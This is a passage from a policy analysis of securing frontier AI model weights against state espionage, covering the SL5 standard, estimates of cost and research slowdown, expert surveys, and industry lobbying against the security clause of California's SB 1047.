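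The SL5 standard is the main attempt since then to make such defence feasible. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from frontier labs. The first version has 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to a US government catalogue. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

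Under this plan, the most capable models run in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. A larger network, also cut off from the internet, surrounds the enclaves and lets researchers and AI systems try out new code in confined environments without a full human review. The strictest rules therefore apply only to the machines that handle the weights. The group hopes this will keep research moving, and says it designed the standard with competitive pressure in mind.

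The wider network has no public services. This suits the lab it is designed for, which is close to automating its own research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling it. The network would be a poor fit for a lab that depends on selling access to its best model. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could continue to run models for users at all under SL5.

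Since 2024, planning has advanced more than equipment. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relies on the computer's main processor, and commercial makers don't claim that their products resist physical attacks. The researchers don't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still discussed hardware modules for securing weights as something that could be built. SL5 therefore remains a target. The objection that it is infeasible is still reasonable against a rule requiring it immediately, but much less so against a rule requiring labs to prepare for it.

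Nevo also favours preparation, and argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems right for research on secure chips, and mostly right for an empty building. But waiting to switch on defences is risky. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so an intruder may already be inside by the time a lab acts.

### Tens of billions, compared with what?

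The largest cost estimate in this literature is Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale SL5 data centres that the government would own and private partners would help run. He doesn't break the figure down. He would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, partly to solve design problems before the expensive construction begins.

Tens of billions of dollars is a lot for a security programme but much less remarkable for an AI data centre. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in the Stargate project over four years. In February 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year. If the figure for security is $30 billion, it equals 6% of the Stargate plan or about two months of Alphabet's capital spending.

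Even this comparison probably overstates the cost of security, because the owner of a secure data centre would have bought most of the chips, power and cooling anyway. The relevant figure is the extra cost of shielding, guards, special hardware and slower construction. If that added 20% to a $30 billion site, security would cost $6 billion, but the 20% is only an illustration and nobody seems to have published a real figure.

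A frontier lab with access to that much capital would have trouble arguing that it can't afford the buildings. It could still argue that they would take too long to build, or that its researchers would get less done inside them.

### The slowdown that nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow AI research. RAND wrote that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it, but did not estimate how much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the five levels to protecting research ideas, expect the constraints to become noticeable at level 3 and to reshape how organisations work at levels 4 and 5, but they do not quantify these effects either.

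The missing number, how much security slows research, could easily matter more than all the others. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research and $100 million on a security team of 100 people, at $1 million each. A 1% slowdown would waste as much as the team costs, and a 10% slowdown would waste $1 billion, before counting any business lost to a faster competitor. Whether SL4 is affordable therefore depends mostly on the size of the slowdown.

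This leaves a lot of room for self-serving bias. Outsiders can look up the price of a building, but only the lab has the information to estimate how much the restrictions would slow its researchers. A lab could measure this by moving one of two similar teams into a restricted environment for a few months and comparing how many experiments each completes. Until a lab publishes a comparison like this, a regulator has little reason to accept its estimate.

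The burden of security also depends on what the lab is trying to protect. A lab can keep its weights in a few places, but its ideas are in people's heads, conversations and notebooks, so protecting them interferes with much more of the working day. The level 4 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include strict rules on international travel, reviews of publications and remote work only from approved locations. Thiergart's 2025 warning of "prohibitive productivity costs" was about the extreme compartmentalisation of information common in secret government programmes. It applies less to a rule that covers only weights, and a developer who opposes such a rule by citing the burden of protecting everything is overstating the rule's burden.

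### Small labs and large ones

RAND's staffing figures show that the costs fall unevenly. SL3 requires a security team of two dozen people or 5% of the organisation, whichever is larger, and SL4 requires about 100 people.

| Developer | SL3 team | SL4 team | SL4 team as a share of all staff before hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with 50 employees | 24 | 100 | 200% |
| Company with 500 employees | 25 | 100 | 20% |
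| Large lab with 5,000 employees | 250 | 250 | 5% |

The large lab needs no extra security staff to go from SL3 to SL4, although it may need different people. The start-up would have to hire twice as many security specialists as it has employees. At $1 million each, these specialists would cost $100 million a year, which is 0.5% of revenue for a lab with $20 billion in revenue and more than many start-ups have ever raised.

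Other fixed costs have the same effect. Designing a special-purpose chip for the connection to the outside world costs about as much for ten servers as for ten thousand, and a small server room needs guards all night just as a large one does. Under the standard, labs should discuss security features with chip makers before the chip makers finalise a design, but a company that buys a few hundred chips has little influence over what NVIDIA builds.

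A start-up has some advantages. With 50 employees, it already meets RAND's limit of 100 people on output-limited access, and it has fewer staff to vet. It also has less old software to replace, whereas Nevo notes that leading labs' code can run to billions of lines. These advantages don't come close to making up for the 100-person team. Shared facilities might help more, because a small company could pay for part of a secure site instead of building its own.

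For a start-up, then, the disproportion objection to SL4 needs no exaggeration, because the security team alone could bankrupt the company.

### Developers who publish their weights

An open-weight developer can't follow any rule that keeps weights secret, whatever it costs, because the developer plans to publish them. The SL4 example allows 5% of the weights to leave in a year, while publication releases all of them at once. Even cheap SL2 protection would conflict with the developer's plans.

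Some security still makes sense for such a company. It can keep a model secret until release, or keep a more capable one unpublished. It also has reason to stop a foreign state from tampering with a model during training, since everyone who downloads the model would get the damaged version. A rule that required protection against tampering, or that covered only unreleased models, would impose the same kinds of costs on it as on other developers of its size.

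If secure chips become common and the slowdown turns out to be small, closed labs should object less to defending against states. Open-weight developers would have as much reason to object as before, because no engineering advance can reconcile a permanent secrecy rule with a plan to publish model weights.

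## What interviews and polls of security experts show

Developers and regulators have no measured figure for how much security against state attackers slows research, so they have to rely on expert judgement. The interviews behind RAND's 2024 study probably provide the fullest public account of that judgement. They are useful here because many of the experts worked for the companies that would have to pay for the security.

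### Who RAND asked, and what

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, so their employers had money at stake. Another four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI companies, so 18 of the 32 had worked at one. Of the rest, six worked on information security for national security agencies, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

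The experts scored 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They used a scale of 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation by a given class of attacker would succeed, with each step covering 20 percentage points. RAND then showed the experts its draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. The published scores roughly reflect the centre of the experts' opinions and are not calculated averages.

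Getting a spy hired scored 1 for criminal groups (at most a 20% chance), 3 for a routine state operation and 5 for a top-priority one (over 80%). Bribery scored 4 even for criminals. These scores are for attacks on an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection, so they don't estimate how a frontier lab would fare. They also take it as given that the attacker is after the weights. The interviews therefore provide some evidence about whether a state would succeed, but almost none about whether it would try.

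RAND disregarded experts' claims that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times. It also noted that even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools, or presume they can't work, especially the tools of the best-resourced states. Ignorance evidently leads some experienced people to underestimate state attackers, even without a financial motive. RAND does not identify these experts' employers.

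### Agreement about criminals, disagreement about states

The experts' views on what an attacker could do were close together for weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) and spread out for stronger ones (OC4 and OC5). They largely agreed on which defences belong in SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued about details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed more fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

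As in the Gordon-Loeb model, opposite views of the threat can both justify not spending. A developer that thinks foreign spies are a minor threat has no reason to pay for SL4 or SL5, and one that thinks their top-priority operations are unstoppable has no reason to pay for SL5. The view in between, that these operations are very hard to stop but worth trying to stop, justifies the most spending. If cost influenced the experts, company staff should have held this middle view less often than government staff did.

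RAND also found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those the experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts disagreed widely on how beneficial and necessary these measures would be, and on how much harm they would do. For example, some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to something like the low tens, while others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

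### Cost or secrecy?

A cost motive would produce roughly this pattern, since doubt is greatest where security costs the most. But honest experts could easily produce it too. States keep their operations secret, so experts have less evidence to help them agree, and a measure that makes researchers much less productive deserves more debate than a password rule.

Some details favour secrecy as the explanation. Scoring an attack doesn't commit anyone to paying for a defence, yet the experts still disagreed about what states can do. They disagreed most about attacks that academics rarely study or that few attackers use. Two examples were side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from things like a machine's electrical emissions, and ready access to large stocks of "zero-days", software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. They disagreed much less about ordinary hacking, which leaves a large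 public record. This evidence isn't conclusive, because obscure attacks also tend to be expensive to defend against.

The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which is a defence against states. If secrecy made every judgement about state attackers uncertain, they should have disagreed about this measure too. Unlike the measures they disputed, confidential computing mostly leaves researchers' habits alone, and labs couldn't yet use it in 2024, so supporting it required nothing of them. This suggests that expense or disruption did affect which defences the experts disputed, though perhaps legitimately. In its first round of interviews, RAND asked what experts would most advocate "taking into account both the security benefits and the costs". An expert who followed that instruction would have been less keen on an expensive or disruptive measure, whoever employed them.

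The dispute about limiting output from the machines that hold the weights looks more suspicious at first, but the opponents could be sincere. Supporters called the limits extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while opponents called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Whether a defence works and how much it disrupts work are separate questions, so people whose answers to both support the same conclusion may be fitting the facts to it. But an engineer thinking of a busy public service could believe both complaints, because a limit loose enough for its ordinary traffic would be too loose to stop a thief.

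RAND's account of the disagreements doesn't compare the 14 company employees with the other 18 experts, so we can't use the interviews to tell a cost motive from honest uncertainty. Even a breakdown by employer would allow only a weak comparison. If scores within each group typically varied by about one point, groups this small would reliably reveal only a gap of at least a full point, or 20 percentage points in the chance of success. Most experts scored only some of the attacks, which would weaken the comparison further.

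### Anonymous polls at security workshops

For his AI 2027 security forecast, Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The polls covered what the RAND interviews had left out. One was on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and Dean reports a "strong consensus" that one would. He takes this as a sign that current security is far from good enough to stop a state.

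Respondents agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. There was also some agreement that this help would have to be a top government priority and that the work would take more than six months. Respondents thought it plausible that a lab would have at least one spy or coerced person even among 200 heavily scrutinised employees. This is consistent with Dean's starting assumption that about 0.5% of the American employees with access to key secrets are compromised. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 people, the chance of at least one being compromised would be about 63%.

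The polls are evidence that most people who work on AI security don't privately deny the threat from state attackers. They also support weak versions of the objections that defending against states is infeasible and that it is the government's responsibility, since a company probably can't reach SL5 alone. When a lab tells legislators it needs the state's help, these specialists agree anonymously.

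But Dean's commentary gives neither the sample sizes nor the number of respondents who worked for labs. People who go to AI security workshops are likely to be more worried than average, and some sell security or want a larger budget for it. We can't tell from the polls whether a head of research, who would lose productivity under the new rules, would have answered the same way.

### Lab staff compared with everyone else

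One survey does separate lab employees from other experts. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. Of the 92 experts invited from labs, universities and civil society in April and May 2023, 51 replied anonymously, including 25 from labs. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

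Two of the statements concern state attackers. One was that labs should take "adequate measures to tackle the risk of state-sponsored or industrial espionage", and 37 of 38 respondents agreed. The other was that a lab's security should rise with its models' capabilities until it matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies, for example by being strong enough to defend against nation states. Of 51 respondents, 45 agreed and three disagreed.

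| What labs should do | Lab staff: mean (number) | Academia and civil society: mean (number) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run background checks on directors and key staff | 1.62 (21) | 1.17 (12) | +0.45 |
| Take adequate measures against espionage | 1.68 (22) | 1.62 (13) | +0.06 |
| Track all copies of the weights | 1.35 (20) | 1.38 (13) | −0.03 |
| Build security that can withstand nation states | 1.28 (25) | 1.59 (22) | −0.31 |
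| Comply with security standards | 1.27 (22) | 1.79 (19) | −0.52 |
| Pause training if a model proves dangerous | 1.36 (25) | 1.91 (22) | −0.55 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.55 (22) | 1.23 (22) | −0.68 |

Lab staff supported "adequate" protection, which commits a company to very little, as much as any other group did, but they were less supportive of a standard that names nation states. At first sight, this fits a cost motive. Lab staff were not more negative in general, since their average across all 50 statements was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia.

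The gap on nation states is uncertain, however. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement, and the margin of error for this one runs from lab staff being almost 0.9 points less supportive than outsiders to about 0.2 points more supportive. The published averages and standard errors also imply that both people who strongly disagreed with the statement worked at labs. Without those two, the lab average rises to 1.57, which means the other lab employees in the sample supported defending against states about as strongly, on average, as outsiders did.

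Lab staff were also not particularly reluctant about measures against spies. The gaps were larger for pausing dangerous training and for notifying a state body, neither of which depends on views of foreign intelligence services. If the differences are real, they look more like a general dislike of costly or external constraints.

The wording probably raised agreement in every group. The statements didn't mention price or deadlines, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask for reasons, so a person who rejected agency-grade security might have thought it unnecessary, impossible or too expensive. The survey and the RAND study also drew on the same small community, so their results are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear. Jason Clinton of Anthropic,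 for example, is a named respondent in the survey and one of the experts RAND thanked.

### National security practitioners in 2026

Government specialists know more about foreign spies and don't pay for a lab's security, so their opinions would be a useful comparison. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April and July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

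None of the 58 findings is an estimate of how likely a state is to steal model weights, so the results don't supply the missing comparison. Asked for the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included hostile misuse, such as AI-enabled cyber or biological weapons, and 39% included security weaknesses in AI systems. Weight theft comes up in the written comments as one of the things poor cybersecurity makes possible. Since the headline questions were about other dangers, the lack of an estimate doesn't show that practitioners consider theft unlikely.

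The comments are more informative about lab claims that outsiders can't check. Many respondents said the government lacked the technical expertise to assess AI for itself. One warned that this makes policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims" and lets companies shape policy for profit. That worry applies to a lab's estimate of how much security would slow its research. The government may know more than the lab about the threat itself, if the officials who read the intelligence talk to those who write the rules.

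The sample was not representative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, sent 350 invitations and acknowledged that people already interested in AI risk may be overrepresented.

### A survey that could isolate the employer's interest

A better survey would ask separately for the chance that a state tries to steal a named lab's weights, the chance that it succeeds against SL3 and against SL4, and the cost of moving from SL3 to SL4. Everyone would judge the same lab, because a start-up employee who correctly thinks their own company is too obscure to be a target could otherwise seem to doubt the threat. Respondents would also judge an attack by a criminal group. A lab employee who gives low odds to every attacker may just be an optimist, but one who gives low odds only to the attackers that are expensive to stop may be influenced by the cost.

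Comparing employers would still not separate the effect of the job from people's reasons for choosing it. Researchers could avoid this problem with random assignment. They could give lab staff the same file of evidence, tell a random half that the company would pay for SL4, and tell the other half that the government would pay and compensate the company for lost research time. Everyone would then estimate the odds of an attempted theft. If the first half gave lower odds, cost would be the likely reason.

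If the two halves gave the same odds, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who have spent years at a lab may keep their opinions even when offered imaginary money, much as Spamann's law students kept their bias after giving up their roles. A second experiment could therefore use security students with no employer and assign each to advise either a lab or a regulator before reading the file.

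Finding enough participants is a bigger obstacle. Reliably detecting a gap of half a point on RAND's scale would take about 63 people in each group, if scores varied by one point as before. The first experiment would therefore need roughly 125 lab employees, five times as many as Schuett and colleagues had. As an easier start, RAND could go back to its interview notes and publish the typical scores for OC3, OC4 and OC5 separately for company staff and everyone else. With so few people, only a large gap would be informative, but the comparison would be the first direct evidence of whether the experts who doubted state attackers were the ones whose employers would have to pay for security.

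## Letters and public arguments over California's SB 1047

No survey has yet separated what AI developers believe about foreign spies from what it would cost them to stop those spies. But in 2024 California's legislature came close to imposing that cost, and companies, investors and trade groups wrote at length about why it shouldn't. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February, would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. One clause required protection from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors", so anyone who hoped to save money by playing down state attackers could have objected to that clause specifically.

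### What the security clause required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training a covered model. The protections had to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe changes to it after training. They also had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from advanced persistent threats.

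SB 1047 defined an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, which let it combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Such an adversary typically aims to get into an organisation's systems and stay there. The definition doesn't mention governments, so a very capable criminal group could have met it.

The clause didn't set a security level. A developer might have argued that SL3 was appropriate for a model that could do little harm, while a regulator might have wanted SL4 for one that could help someone build a biological weapon. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of a late version of the bill in an archive of AI laws, includes some guidance on such disputes. Developers had to consider industry best practice and federal guidance, and a court judging whether a developer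 had taken reasonable care could compare its safety plan with those of similar developers. This could have given the labs a shared interest in modest plans, because neglecting state attackers looks more reasonable when every other lab does the same.

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, counted only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold, so the bill mostly concerned models that nobody had built yet.

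SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, or asked a court to order better security before any harm occurred. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

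The bill's penalties were small compared with the cost of stopping a state attacker. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million. The SL4 security team in the earlier estimate would cost ten times that much every year, so a developer that worried only about the penalty would not have hired it. Damages could have been much larger, though. A theft of weights might also have triggered a penalty by itself, since the bill doesn't specify whose property must be stolen.

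### How the wording changed

The February version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was more explicit about spies. Its security clause named theft of the weights and their "escape" from the developer's custody, but applied only until the developer made a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the same exemption in its analysis of the March version. At that stage the penalties were 10% and 30% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

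This exemption would have given developers an incentive to play down what their models could do, because a developer could have avoided the security duty by judging its model harmless. It would have gained nothing by arguing that no state would try to steal the model.

In June the Assembly committee proposed removing the rest of the exemption, so that the duty would apply to every covered model. The final clause no longer mentioned theft, but "unauthorized access" covers it, and the bill still required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe. Legislators also added "reasonable" before the list of protections. Over the summer, lobbying led them to remove a proposed state agency, the threat of perjury charges and much of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The first and final versions both included the phrase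 about advanced persistent threats.

Fortune (2024) reported that the Senate approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The final bill passed on 28 and 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, in a passage of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted. The security clause never took effect, and legislators had to decide in later laws which attackers to name.

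### What the letters contained about security

Investors and trade groups wrote most of the opposition letters. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a 14-page reply to his defence of the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, had objected to the first version in March. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on behalf of a coalition of business groups, and made much the same case to legislators in its *Floor Alert*. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, also wanted a veto. So did the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched to promote open AI development.

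Among the frontier labs, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, while Anthropic (2024) offered in July to support it if legislators made a long list of changes. Legislators made many of them, and in August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted letters from Meta, Google and Y Combinator, an investor in very young start-ups. More than 140 technology companies signed the Y Combinator letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

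| Writer | Words on the security clause | Main complaint | Closest of the five objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Lists "cybersecurity protections" among duties "expensive and burdensome to comply with" | Liability, vagueness, harm to start-ups | Disproportion |
| Y Combinator | None in the passages the press quoted | "Vague language"; harm to open-source AI | Disproportion |
| Chamber of Progress | None | Developers must guard against "imagined threats of machines run amok" | Disproportion; infeasibility, but of preventing misuse |
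| California Chamber of Commerce and allies | None | Liability for what others do with a model; compliance costs | Disproportion; government responsibility, meaning federal rules |
| SIIA and CTA | None | Developers must "attempt the impossible" by foreseeing all misuse | Infeasibility, but of preventing misuse |
| AI Alliance | None | "Undue burdens" on open-source development | Disproportion |
| Meta | None in the passages the press quoted | Would "deter AI innovation in California" | Disproportion |
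| Google | None in the passages the press quoted | Would make California unattractive for AI companies | Disproportion |
| OpenAI | None | National security belongs "at the federal level" | Government responsibility, meaning federal rules |
| Anthropic, July | None on the clause; wants courts to order weights kept to a "high security standard" instead of deleted | State enforcement before any harm | Disproportion |
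| Anthropic, August | None | Remaining ambiguity about enforcement | None; calls the burden "feasible" |

In these letters and quotations, no one denied that foreign states would steal model weights. The writers objected to cost, vagueness and liability, and they were nearly always concerned with misuse. They complained that a developer might be held liable for what a customer or a stranger did with its model.

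Some statements that played down the threats behind the bill were about catastrophes such as a biological attack, not theft by state attackers. The California Chamber of Commerce described the bill as a response to "threats that in no way appear to be imminent". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "theoretical", on the grounds that nobody had yet used a model of the kind the bill covered to cause mass casualties. Someone could accept both statements and still expect Chinese intelligence to copy a model's weights soon.

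However, these claims would have weakened the case for security indirectly. If a stolen model can't cause a catastrophe, most of the harm to outsiders disappears, and with it most of the reason to require a lab to spend more on security than it would choose to. The trade groups could make this argument without mentioning spies, and it also applied to the rest of the bill.

OpenAI's position resembled the government-responsibility objection, but OpenAI did not ask the government to guard its weights or pay for guarding them. It argued that federal agencies have the expertise to handle national security and that the federal government should write the rules. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A federal law with the same security clause would have cost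 OpenAI about as much, so the argument is hard to explain as an attempt to save money on security, unless OpenAI expected Congress to pass nothing. Anthropic said in August that it did not expect Congress to pass a law in the time available.

### The one direct complaint

Andreessen Horowitz was the only letter writer in the table to complain about the security duty itself, and it did so briefly. It quoted the clause as far as "cybersecurity protections", leaving out the part about advanced persistent threats. It said start-ups "just getting off the ground" would struggle with the protections, along with written safety protocols, annual reviews and audits, but did not estimate what the protections would cost.

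That complaint depends on the claim that the bill covered start-ups. The firm argued that even young AI companies often spend more than $100 million on training, noting that many had raised more than that from investors. But a company can raise that much without spending it all on the computing power for one model. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. This was a mistake, because that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model. The developers had trained those three from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations.

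A start-up that trained a $100 million model would have had a real grievance. Security staff alone would cost it the equivalent of about a quarter of its training budget every year at SL3, and the whole budget at SL4. Under the clause, the company couldn't have known which level a court would consider appropriate. Andreessen Horowitz devoted a section of its letter to the bill's vague wording, including its definition of artificial intelligence, but didn't make this point.

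Y Combinator's signatories had less at stake. Probably very few of them could expect to spend $100 million training a model, which was already the bill's threshold when they signed in June. If security costs had been their main worry, the exemption should have satisfied them. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), their letter warned of damage to open-source AI and to competition. Those concerns fit companies that build products on models others publish and would suffer if Meta stopped publishing its own.

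### China as a competitor

The letters do mention foreign governments, nearly always as competitors in AI. Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the bill would give other countries a chance to dominate AI. OpenAI wanted federal rules partly to keep America's advantage over China.

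If China is the main competitor, stealing American weights is one of the quickest ways for it to catch up, and a security duty would help prevent that. None of the writers drew this conclusion. Andreessen Horowitz did mention hackers, but only where they counted against the bill. It argued that the shutdown switch the bill required would make models "vulnerable to hackers and bad actors", and that bad actors could obtain a developer's secrets through public records requests. (The final bill exempted safety plans and audit reports from those requests.) The firm evidently recognised that AI companies could be attacked.

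Lobbyists do this on every subject, and we shouldn't expect a balanced assessment in a letter asking for a veto. So we can infer from the pattern that the writers selected their arguments, but little about what they believed.

### Why silence on the clause proves little

These letters don't deny the threat from foreign spies, which counts slightly against the idea that developers play it down to save money. The evidence is weak because there are other reasons to leave the subject out. The penalties and the liability for misuse were probably a bigger worry than a flexible duty to take reasonable precautions. A trade group would also have sounded foolish telling legislators that China wasn't interested in American AI. Some writers may also have agreed with the clause.

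Suppose that a company wanting to play down state attackers would leave them out of its letter 80% of the time, and that a company with no such wish would do so 95% of the time. Someone who began with even odds should then lower the probability that the company wanted to play them down from 50% to about 46% after reading one letter that doesn't mention them. Seven independent letters would lower it to about 23%. But these letters were not independent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed the California Chamber of Commerce's letter, and Chamber of Progress' notice of the NetChoice letter, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, lists both the Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as signatories. Because the groups behind the seven letters share members and talking points, the letters may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

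Supporters of the bill overlooked the cost of the clause too. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" because of the $100 million threshold, the similarity of the risk assessments to existing guidelines, and the limits on the shutdown duty. None of these reasons concerns the cost of keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Apparently neither side considered that cost central to the dispute.

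Anthropic's letters are more useful because they show one company's views before and after the bill became cheaper to comply with. Its attitude to the bill changed, but it described the danger in much the same way. In July it expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and in August it thought serious misuse was possible in as little as one to three years. We would expect this consistency from a company that honestly objected to the bill's costs as out of proportion to the danger. However, the comparison covers only misuse, since neither letter discusses theft by states.

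In the July letter, Anthropic also proposed a change that would have weakened the security clause, though the proposal did not mention that clause. It wanted the state to require developers to publish safety plans but not to prescribe or enforce their contents. A developer would be held responsible for a poor plan after the plan had contributed to a catastrophe. This approach works less well for espionage than it might for products that visibly injure people, because a state that steals a model will try to hide the theft, and nobody may ever trace a later attack to the stolen copy. A lab that expects to escape blame has little reason to pay for protection in advance. Anthropic acknowledged in the same letter that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It said it opposed prescriptive rules because nobody yet knew which precautions worked, but this was less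 true of computer security than of AI safety testing.

### Carr's objection that the clause demanded the impossible

The most direct criticism of the clause came from Jeffrey Carr, who writes about cyber warfare and doesn't train models. In *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the clause the bill's biggest flaw. He argued that no organisation can keep "a patient and dedicated adversary" out of its network, because attackers can always exploit software or the people who use it. He said that well-protected government agencies, banks and defence organisations had all failed to keep such attackers out.

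Carr thought the bill could make matters worse. An outside auditor would become part of the lab's supply chain, and a spy who broke into the auditing firm could send the lab an infected attachment that its staff would have good reason to open. The lab would then face penalties, while the security company whose product missed the attack would point to a contract that excluded its liability. Carr quoted such terms from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. He wanted the federal government to regulate software vendors before anyone regulated AI developers.

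Commenters replied that Carr had misread the duty. The clause required appropriate protections, and a developer that had them would not break the law just because a spy got past them. Carr answered that investigators would almost certainly blame the lab after any breach, unless it could prove that a supplier had been negligent.

The commenters were right about the text. Carr was quoting an older version, which lacked the word "reasonable" and the rule limiting penalties to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent risk. The final wording made his reading even less plausible. But his worry about hindsight is fair. After a theft, a missed precaution looks obvious, and the bill left judges to decide what had been appropriate against an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion. A published standard would have helped, since a lab could then have shown that it met SL3 or SL4 before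 the theft.

Carr's objection also treats protection as all or nothing, although defences that a top-priority operation can beat may still stop a routine one. His argument works against a duty to guarantee success, but SB 1047 never imposed that duty. Whatever his motives, he wasn't playing down state attackers, because his case depended on their being highly capable.

### If theft is inevitable, why keep secrets?

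Supporters of open-weight models made a bolder argument from the same premise. Mark Zuckerberg published his letter defending them on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, while the bill was before the Assembly. He argued that models are easy to steal because they fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly prepared to stop a spy. Keeping models closed, he wrote, would therefore leave the best AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. He concluded that America would do better to publish its models and stay ahead by innovating faster.

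His remark about the thumb drive was true of his own product. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they would fit on the one-terabyte drives that shops already sold.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had gone further that March. After the investor Vinod Khosla compared publishing advanced AI to publishing the secrets of the Manhattan Project, Andreessen replied on X that the labs had nothing like that project's security. He assumed that China had already penetrated all of them and was downloading their research and code every night.

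Both men had invested in open models and rated theft as very likely, but their firms still opposed the bill. This fits the earlier prediction that open-weight developers would be more likely to argue that defence is hopeless than that spies are harmless.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener doesn't argue that Chinese spies have free access to every American lab, even in its section on open-source models, which praises their transparency and benefits for competition. Perhaps the firm's lawyers just preferred legal arguments. But the argument is also a risky way to oppose a security clause, because a legislator who accepts it may decide that the clause should be stronger.

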